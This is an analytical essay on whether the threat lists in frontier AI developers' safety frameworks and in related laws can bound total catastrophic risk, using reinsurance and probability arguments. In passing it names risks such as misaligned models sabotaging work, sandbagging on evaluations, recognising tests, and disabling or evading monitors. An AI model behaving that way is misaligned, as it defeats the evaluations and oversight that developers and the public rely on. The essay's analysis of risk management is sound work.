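# Whether the Threat Lists in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Can Bound Total Risk

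## Safety frameworks, catastrophe insurance and the question

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its systems. Most frameworks cover a short list of threats, which usually includes biological weapons. Some developers add sabotage by misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The developer then assesses the risk from each threat separately. If it shows that every threat on the list poses low risk, has it shown that total risk is low?

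Whether a threat list can bound total risk depends on how much risk the list leaves out, and AI developers have little experience to judge that by. Property insurers have more, because they have used lists of simulated disasters to price hurricane and earthquake coverage for decades. They have sometimes paid heavily for losses that were missing from the lists. Their record tests much the same inference, from listed risks to total risk.

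### Where safety frameworks came from

The first safety framework was the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic (2026) dates the policy's first version to 19 September 2023. The concept came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A week after Anthropic's policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explained that a developer should specify what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous until those measures improve.

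METR gave biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need safeguards that stop users from getting such help, and security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that lacked the safeguards would have to refrain from using the model, even internally. If it lacked the security, it would have to protect the weights as best it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was strong enough.

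When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it called these "if-then" commitments: if a model passes a stated level of capability, the company brings in stricter safeguards. The Centre for the Governance of AI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that early versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

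The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed on the opening day, 21 May 2024, to publish frameworks of their own, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The text they accepted, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks each company to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

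METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put the number at twelve or more and noted that it had more than doubled within the year.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and legislators have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). In the European Union, developers who sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued fuller versions as the American and European compliance deadlines approached.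 The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### Threat models and capability thresholds

A threat model is a described route by which an AI system could cause or enable serious harm. "A novice uses the model's advice to make and release a known pathogen" is a simple threat model with an actor, a means and an outcome. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would open that route to a dangerous degree without further safeguards from its developer.

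Developers derive capability thresholds from the threats they list. In the passage of Google DeepMind's framework that METR reproduces, the company first identifies and analyses "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. It then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so, and that set becomes the threshold. The remaining work is mostly testing. If a model is well below the threshold, the developer treats the threat as low, and if it is at or near the threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards or stops.

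So the list of paths comes first, and the words "main" and "foreseeable" both narrow it. A path left off the list gets no threshold, and nobody tests for it specifically. Some safeguards may still help against it. Protecting the model weights from theft, for example, helps regardless of how a thief planned to use them. But the developer will have no finding on whether the risk from that path is high or low.

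Capability thresholds also limit what a developer can say about the threats on its list. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading developers, contrasts them with risk thresholds, which set how likely and how large a harm may be. Aviation regulators can use risk thresholds, such as an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. The Forum considers risk estimates for frontier AI too hard to produce reliably at present because there is little history, the failures may be of new kinds, and the results depend on how people and institutions respond. Most developers have therefore settled on capabilities, which are easier to measure but only a proxy for risk.

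The findings "below the threshold in biology" and "below the threshold in cyberattack" cannot be added to reach a total risk, at least until someone says what probability of harm each one stands for.

Even a finding that the risk from a listed threat is "low" or "not low" can rest on judgement as much as on measurement. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which was probably sensible.

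### Insurance, reinsurance and catastrophe models

An insurer takes a premium and promises to pay if a specified kind of loss occurs. A peril is a cause of such loss, such as an earthquake, windstorm or flood. The insured loss from a disaster is the part of the damage that insurers must pay for. It can be much smaller than the total damage because many owners have no cover and policies contain exclusions, deductibles and limits.

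Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. A company that covers 100,000 houses along one coast can predict its bill for kitchen fires fairly well, because the fires are mostly independent of each other. But a hurricane can damage thousands of those houses on the same night and could ruin the company. So the company pays a reinsurer to take on part of the loss, often everything between two agreed amounts. The reinsurer spreads its commitments around the world, since a hurricane in Florida doesn't make an earthquake in Japan more likely. Much of its property business therefore covers rare and very large losses, which safety frameworks also address.

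Past claims are a poor guide to catastrophe losses, because the worst events may come once in a century or less. Insurers therefore use catastrophe models. These programs simulate thousands of possible disasters, estimate the physical damage each would do to a given set of properties, and convert the damage into money owed under the policies. From the results, an insurer can estimate the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount, which it uses to set premiums, limit how much business it takes in one place and decide how much reinsurance to buy. In *Managing Physical Climate Risk*, a research brief for the Geneva Association, an insurers' group, Golnaraghi traces the development of these models to a series of insolvencies after major catastrophes in the United States and Europe in the 1980s. Insurers now rely on the models so heavily that regulators in some jurisdictions require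 a model to be officially certified before companies may use it.

Reinsurance is a useful test for AI safety frameworks because reinsurers similarly reason from lists, peril by peril and region by region, and they find out when a list was too short. If a policy covers a kind of damage that the model omits, the reinsurer still has to pay, so the omission shows up as a dated claim for a specific amount.

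AI developers get no such correction for the worst harms. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred. Near misses might be a substitute, but they are poorly recorded.

Insurers also know a good deal about where their models fall short. Golnaraghi asks the industry to extend the models to several neglected sources of loss. One is contingent business interruption, the income a firm loses because a supplier or customer suffered the damage. Another is demand surge, the rise in repair costs when a whole region needs builders at once. In both cases the model may well include the disaster but omit part of the loss. Supervisors in Europe, among others, expect reinsurers to hold capital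 for material risks that their models leave out, so someone has to estimate them. The comparison with AI developers is limited, chiefly because reinsurers have long loss records and contracts that cap what they owe, and AI developers have neither.

### Priority, completeness and bound

Arguments about threat lists often conflate three questions: whether the list sets sensible priorities, whether it is complete, and whether it supports a bound on total risk. The answers can differ for the same list.

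A list of priorities can leave things out on purpose and still be sensible, if it puts effort where it does most good. An insurer with a limited budget for modelling would be right to start with the perils likely to cost it most, even if that left hail off the list. METR argued in 2023 that frontier AI safety policies would help developers decide which tests were most crucial to run and which protective measures to improve first. Anthropic says in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that the company wants to keep to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. This remark is mainly about legal obligations, which the company handles in other documents, so it should not be read as an admission that important threats are missing, though it does describe a policy written to focus on certain risks.

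Completeness is a different property, meaning that the list includes every route to catastrophe. It is hard to know when a list is complete. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criteria for a "sufficient" set of scenarios, and they judge coverage to be partial even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attack methods. A developer can still look for risks it has missed. But when Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover only what companies have promised in their frameworks, and some may do more in practice.

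A bound is a figure, or a stated level, that total risk is shown not to exceed. A complete list of threats is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. An insurance policy that pays at most $10 million per event on a building bounds the insurer's loss from each event without listing any perils, because the cap applies whether the cause is fire, flood or something nobody has thought of. A developer could list every route to catastrophe and still have no bound, if all it could say of each route was that the model seemed to be below a threshold. A bound requires some limit on the risk from unlisted routes as well as from listed ones.

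Without that limit, adding up the listed threats gives a lower bound on total risk, provided the estimates for those threats are not too high. Jackson and colleagues report the workshop's suggestion that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds, since any omitted scenario can only add to the total. A lower bound is often good enough for choosing between two safeguards, where the ranking matters more than the absolute level. They consider it less suitable for setting a threshold or giving an assurance of safety, which depend on how bad things could be at most.

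It is not entirely clear how far developers have promised to bound total risk. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' text commits companies to go ahead only if they assess that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". This could be a promise about each listed threat separately or about all severe risk from a model. Only the second reading requires a bound on total risk. Under the first, unlisted threats are not covered, and a company could fully comply while total risk was high.

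Anthropic's current policy goes a step further towards assessing total risk. The company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must give the criteria Anthropic used to choose which threats to assess, and the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. It must also include an "overall risk assessment", but the policy does not specify a method for it.

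## The threats that frameworks and laws list

The "overall risk assessment" that Anthropic has promised to publish starts from a list of threats, as do the assessments of the other large developers. The lists are short and all include biological and chemical weapons, but they otherwise differ. Some of the differences would be hard to explain if each developer had tried to name every route to catastrophe.

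Anthropic's entries come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI has two lists. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own policy, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its obligations under Californian and European law. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Meta's entries come from its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of a policy it used to call the Frontier AI Framework. Google DeepMind's entries come from the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

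| Developer | Document and date | Listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research and development |
| OpenAI (own policy) | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
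| OpenAI (legal compliance) | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, undated | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |

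OpenAI's list may not last much longer. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Most of the framework dates from December 2023. Two weeks after the report, OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds to a new model.

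### What the entries cover

A label such as "biological weapons" can cover less than it seems to. Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred specialists worldwide.

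Meta divides the same field differently. In one of its scenarios, a well-resourced and highly skilled group obtains an existing high-impact agent and scales up production. Neither of Anthropic's thresholds obviously covers this group, since its members aren't novices and the weapon isn't new. Anthropic's safeguards against novices would probably hinder them too. But Anthropic could find that a model falls below both thresholds and still not know how much the model could help them.

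Developers may also test only part of what they list. Anthropic's entry for automated research and development covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and its examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it thinks models are probably strongest there, finds the field easier to assess than the others, and expects that faster AI research could bring on the other threats quickly. This is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves three of the four examples untested.

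The lists probably differ most strikingly on cyberattack. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all name it, but Anthropic has no threshold for people who use its models to attack computer systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its current policy, does mention a team that monitors the use of its models in cyberattacks. Anthropic's sabotage threat also includes a model that inserts or exploits security flaws on its own initiative. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and it may have judged that attacks by human hackers are unlikely to be that severe.

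OpenAI now treats the same threat as pressing. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra is the first of the company's models to be placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Both companies' priorities could be sensible, given their different ideas of what counts as catastrophic. But if cyberattack is a route to catastrophe, Anthropic's list is incomplete.

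### How a threat gets onto a list

An appendix to the Risk Report gives the criteria behind Anthropic's four entries. The main one is a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. Anthropic relates this to expected damage, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size and summed over all the harms:

expected damage = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Here p is the probability of a harm and h is its size. Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates these quantities and sometimes just reasons informally about which threats would score highly.

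This is a good way to choose priorities, but a list of the highest-scoring threats can omit most of the total risk. Suppose four threats each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and sixty others each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one just as bad. A developer with limited staff would be right to work on the four, even though the sixty together contribute more risk, about 6 in 1,000 compared with about 4 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the real risk could be far more concentrated in the top few threats. Ranking the threats is not enough to find out, because that also requires estimating the combined risk from the less likely ones.

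Anthropic also asks for a clear role for AI, meaning that AI must add risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create. This keeps the work focused on things an AI developer can influence, but it might exclude cases where AI makes an existing danger slightly worse. If the danger is very large, even that small increase could matter a lot in expectation.

Another criterion is a threat's historical record. Anthropic gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Without some check like this, a list could fill up with far-fetched scenarios. But the check also counts against threats with no track record, and the exception helps only if someone has already worked out why AI would change the pattern.

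The remaining factors partly offset this. Anthropic considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and it favours prevention for threats that are hard to detect early and respond to. The second factor gives some weight to dangers that would come as a surprise, but Anthropic can only weigh dangers that someone has already thought of.

OpenAI's criteria emphasize measurement more. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if the associated risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" excludes risks that people could already cause without the AI system. The last condition excludes harms that build slowly enough for society to notice and repair them.

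A threat can therefore be severe and plausible but still be left off the list because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI has separate Research Categories for capabilities that could risk severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria, and it is developing threat models and evaluations for them. They include long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, all of which could matter a great deal if a model were misaligned.

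Nuclear and radiological threats are in the same group. OpenAI gives two kinds of reason for doing less about them. First, a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get. Second, much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and OpenAI cannot fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. The physical barriers are a reason to think the risk is low, but the secrecy only makes it harder to assess. A reader of the tracked list can't tell how much each reason contributed to leaving nuclear weapons off it.

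Meta uses nearly the same criteria but treats measurability as part of plausibility. An outcome counts as plausible only if Meta can identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one threat scenario along that pathway that the company can simulate. Meta says this keeps the framework practical and led by evidence. It accepts that some catastrophic harms will fail the criteria, for instance because they unfold gradually, and leaves those to other safety processes.

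Developers have a practical reason to prefer measurable threats. As the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, they can measure capabilities more easily than risks, and a threshold that nobody can test does little to help them decide whether to release a model. But how easily a threat can be measured has no obvious connection with how dangerous it is. A developer that selects threats for measurability will tend to have good evidence about the threats it lists and much weaker evidence about the rest. None of these criteria requires a developer to check whether the listed threats make up most of the risk.

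### How the lists have changed

OpenAI's handling of persuasion shows how a threat can leave a list and return without anyone learning much more about how dangerous it is. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, but in April 2025 it moved the category outside the Preparedness Framework. The company would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported mixed reactions to the revised framework as a whole, with some experts praising its clearer categories and its emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, and others concerned.

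Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed the threat again, as "harmful manipulation", in the framework it wrote for regulators. The company calls its approach there exploratory, and still thinks that monitoring after release suits these risks better than testing models beforehand. OpenAI didn't have to change its mind about the danger to list it, because the European Code of Practice names manipulation as a risk that developers must assess.

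Anthropic has revised its entries more often. According to the policy's changelog, in October 2024 it downgraded autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind would not require stricter safeguards. At the same time it added a threshold for AI research, partly because rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it added another for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It has since rewritten the threshold for novel weapons, and it revised the one for automated research in April and July 2026.

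The July revision mainly concerned a case in which AI tools greatly speed up AI research but other sources of progress slow down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend may well continue and the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. A model could therefore do much of the research without crossing it, provided the model could not yet replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define precisely.

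Meta's change matters more for the question of total risk. Its first framework, from February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The second adds loss of control, by which Meta means that people can no longer steer, alter, contain or switch off an AI system capable of significant real-world effects, and have no feasible way to recover that ability. Meta lists failures of control rather than the disasters that might follow, because it doubts that anyone could reasonably foresee many of them.

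There are two such failures. Meta could lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, perhaps because the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. It could also lose the ability to monitor a model in operation, if the model disables its monitors or learns to evade them. Meta's research suggested that many routes to loss of control involve the same few failures. If so, guarding against those failures would also give some protection against routes that nobody has described.

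This seems a better way to deal with unlisted disasters than trying to imagine each one. How much it covers depends on how many routes pass through the two failures. Meta chose those failures partly because it could identify and measure the pathways leading to them. It has left other threat models for further research, though it thinks some of them may be similarly important.

### What developers say about coverage

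Anthropic is fairly open that its catastrophic-risk policy focuses on a few threats. It studies many other risks, including threats to child safety, effects on jobs, and models that deceive users by flattering them. But it believes that giving a few threats extra attention will produce more robust safeguards and analyses than "spreading ourselves thin" over many more. It adds that the results will often partly generalise to other threats, as protecting model weights from theft does. A developer that assessed fifty threats shallowly might well end up less safe than one that worked hard on four.

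The difficulty comes when Anthropic moves from the four threats to its activities as a whole. In its February 2026 report, it rated the risk from automated research very low, the risks from sabotage and known chemical and biological weapons very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons low with substantial uncertainty. In a two-sentence overall assessment, Anthropic then states that risks are low for each of its priority threat models, with the caveat that the effects of accelerating AI progress are difficult to analyse, and concludes that continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

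That conclusion concerns everything Anthropic does, but the ratings behind it cover only four threats. The overall assessment doesn't estimate the risk from other threats. (The chapter on sabotage does consider pathways beyond the eight it describes in detail, but only pathways to sabotage.) The conclusion would be sound if the risk from other threats were low, and Anthropic may believe that it is. But Anthropic would need to argue for this, because its criteria for choosing threats don't establish it.

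Meta is more explicit about the gap. In a footnote, it acknowledges that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario and that there could always be "unknown unknowns". But elsewhere it says its assessments are intended to determine "an upper bound of the risk" from a model before safeguards. The two statements are compatible only if the upper bound applies to the listed scenarios. Meta tests models with generous computing budgets, useful tools and, for some releases, extra training, to see close to the most they can do in each scenario. This may well bound a model's capability at the tested tasks, but it can't bound the harm a model could cause by a route Meta has not tested.

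Even for tested capabilities, OpenAI is more cautious than Meta. In its legal framework, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because better tools and techniques can later draw more out of the same model. The two companies disagree partly about method, since Meta also tries to allow for such improvements. But OpenAI's position is the safer default when people will keep developing new ways to use a model for months after its release.

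Meta's framework also contains a partial catch-all. A model can reach the critical level, at which Meta may continue development only with adequate safeguards, partly because of novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound". Few developers have written anything so close to a rule for unlisted risks. It is unclear how much the rule covers, since the sentence also requires that the model would uniquely enable one of the threat scenarios. The rule can also help only after someone at Meta has noticed the novel risk.

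Developers can also search for threats that aren't yet on their lists. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a process for identifying unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Meta holds periodic workshops where staff and, where relevant, outside experts try to identify new outcomes and scenarios, and it designs new tests if they find any. These are sensible steps, and such workshops could well have found some of the threats now on the lists. But developers can't tell from them how many threats remain to be found, at least without some record of how often later events surprised the participants.

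Such commitments seem uncommon or weak, since Stelling and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit SaferAI, gave most companies near-zero scores for identifying unknown risks. Across all their criteria, the median framework earned 18% of the available marks. The scores reflect only written commitments, so a developer with an excellent team searching for new threats would get no credit if its framework never mentioned the team. Written commitments still matter for bounding total risk, because outsiders can't rely on a search they know nothing about.

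### Two legal designs

California and the European Union made different choices about what a developer's list should contain. California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by how severe the harm is and what the model does. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model doing one of the things listed in the law.

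The named routes are fairly specific. The model might give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

So a disaster can pass the severity test and still fall outside the definition. If a criminal group directed every stage of a cyberattack and used a model only for advice, the attack would not seem to fit the cyberattack route, however much damage it did, because people were overseeing the model's conduct. The "single incident" condition also excludes some large losses. A thousand unconnected frauds costing $2 million each would add up to $2 billion, but none would come near the threshold on its own. Insurance policies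 that cover named perils and count losses event by event use similar wording. It makes the parties' obligations clear but leaves others to bear some large losses.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also lists four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign the Code must assess all four. They must also list other risks that could stem from their model, drawing on broad types of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then decide which of those other risks are systemic.

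On paper this is much closer to what a bound would need, because a developer must look beyond the named threats. But it is harder to enforce. A regulator can check whether a developer tested for cyber offence, but it would be much harder to show that the developer should have thought of a threat it missed, unless another company had listed that threat or an incident had already revealed it.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives an early indication of what the wider duty produces. It describes a search that draws on the company's own research, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. The categories that the framework currently addresses as a result are the same four that the Code names. The published document is only a summary of what OpenAI keeps for the European rules, so the full version may record other candidates and why the company rejected them. These four may also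 be the main risks.

Developers' and regulators' lists agree partly because each group has borrowed from the other, which makes the agreement less reassuring. GovAI notes that developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's legal framework in turn follows the categories in those rules, and its definition of severe harm repeats much of the California bill's wording. A threat that the first developers overlooked could be missing from both kinds of list.

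## What a bound on total risk requires

A threat that developers and regulators have both overlooked would matter less if a developer could show that total risk stays below some level, whatever its list leaves out. The developer would first have to define risk, because it could bound at least three quantities.

### Three kinds of ceiling

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. From the answers, an analyst can draw a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. A bound can limit this curve in different ways (the figures here are invented):

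- A ceiling on expected harm limits the average, as in "no more than 100 deaths a year on average".
- A ceiling on the probability of severe harm limits the chance of reaching a set level of damage, as in "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a million deaths or more".
- A ceiling on the worst possible harm limits the damage itself, however unlikely, as in "never more than 10,000 deaths".

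A ceiling on expected harm also limits the chance of severe harm. If expected deaths are at most 100 a year, the chance of a million or more deaths in a year can't exceed 1 in 10,000, because a higher chance would push the average above 100. But a limit on the chance of severe harm doesn't limit expected harm in the same way, because expected harm also depends on how severe the disaster is. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster adds 100 expected deaths a year if the disaster kills a million people, but roughly 800,000 if it kills everyone alive. Kaplan and Garrick raise a related objection to the formula "risk is probability times consequence", which treats a rare disaster and a frequent small accident as the same. They prefer to look at the whole curve of how likely each level of harm is.

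Insurers can cap the worst case by contract. AI developers can't, so they are mostly left with the other two ceilings.

When Anthropic rates the risk from a threat as "low" or "very low", the most natural reading is that the catastrophe is improbable, since the kind of catastrophe is already fixed. The rating could also mean that expected harm is low, if the company has weighed how bad the catastrophe would be. It can't mean that the worst case is mild, because Anthropic chose these threats partly for their potential damage. But the company's overall conclusion, that its work passes a societal cost-benefit test, depends on expected harm, so a low probability supports it only together with some judgment of severity.

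On any of these readings, a number is missing. Qualitative assessments generally produce adjectives such as "small", as Paté-Cornell notes in a paper for the Hoover Institution, whereas quantitative ones give probabilities and consequences. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on how well they define the risk the company will tolerate, and every one scored below 25%.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives an example of what a developer could write instead: "No more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Other industries have much stricter ceilings. American aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), British nuclear regulators treat a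 risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Ziosi and colleagues also note that many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. This makes "low" harder to interpret. If the baseline rises with each release, every new model could add little risk while total risk keeps climbing. A bound on marginal risk therefore bounds total risk only if someone also bounds the baseline.

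### Adding up the listed threats

Whichever quantity a developer chooses, the starting point is an identity:

total risk = risk through listed threats + unlisted remainder

This is true by definition, because the remainder is whatever the list leaves out. Expected harms simply add, as long as the developer assigns each harm to one side or the other. Probabilities need slightly more care, since a year with both a listed and an unlisted catastrophe should count once:

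P(any catastrophe) = P(a listed one) + P(an unlisted one and no listed one)

For the listed part, probability theory provides a very convenient rule called the union bound. If L₁ to Lₙ are the listed threats, then

P(at least one of L₁ … Lₙ occurs) ≤ P(L₁) + P(L₂) + … + P(Lₙ)

Adding the threats' separate probabilities counts a year twice if two of them occur in it, so the sum can be higher than the chance that at least one occurs, but never lower. If three threats each have a 0.1% chance per year, the chance of at least one is 0.3% if they never occur in the same year, 0.2997% if they are independent, and 0.1% if they always occur together. A developer can therefore get a ceiling of 0.3% without knowing how the threats are related.

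But the inequality doesn't include the remainder, which is the risk from unlisted threats. The 0.3% would be equally correct whether those threats added a 0.001% or a 5% chance of catastrophe. Better estimates of the listed threats would lower the sum on the right but would not change the remainder.

### Four premises

To get from "every listed risk is low" to "total risk is low", a developer needs something like the following premises:

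1. It has assessed every listed risk correctly.
2. It has counted the ways in which threats could interact.
3. The unlisted remainder is small.
4. The assessment as a whole is sound.

These requirements overlap somewhat. A developer that knew its estimates were correct, its interactions counted and its remainder small would not need to ask whether its assessment was sound. In practice it only has arguments for those things, and soundness is about how far anyone can rely on them. Each risk rated "low" must also be low enough that the total stays low when the risks are added, which is a minor concern with four threats but a serious one with four hundred.

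For an upper bound, the risk estimates need not be exact, as long as they are not too low. But several could be too low for the same reason. The union bound holds even when threats tend to occur together, but it does not correct for an error shared by several estimates. If a model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, its developer could underestimate its abilities in biology, cyberattack and AI research all at once.

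Interactions between events can make the separate estimates wrong even when each looks reasonable. Suppose the chance of a biological attack this year is 0.1% if a model's weights stay secure and 2% if someone steals them, and the chance of theft is 5%. A developer that assumes its security will hold would estimate the risk at 0.1%. The correct figure is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%, nearly twice as high. The union bound works only if each estimate already includes the effects of other events, as the 0.195% figure does.

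Threats can also combine into a catastrophe that no single assessment covers. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. Each company might have tested its own algorithm thoroughly without finding the problem. A combination like this belongs to the unlisted remainder unless somebody has listed it as a separate threat.

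The lower the ceiling on total risk, the smaller the remainder must be. If a developer wanted to keep total annual risk below 1% and had shown that the listed threats contribute at most 0.3%, the remainder would only need to be below 0.7%. More than two thirds of the total risk could then come from unlisted threats, and the bound would still hold. A fairly crude limit on the remainder might therefore be enough for a high ceiling, but a ceiling of one in a million would need a far better argument. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how much a search has missed.

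### The chance that the assessment is wrong

The question of soundness has its own literature, much of it about physics experiments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it has really given the probability on the assumption that its own argument is right. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

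P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which in the example is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two chances and adding the report's figure puts the overall probability at just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

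The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though they have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right.

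The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, shows how the chance of an error in a safety argument can far exceed the risk it estimates. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

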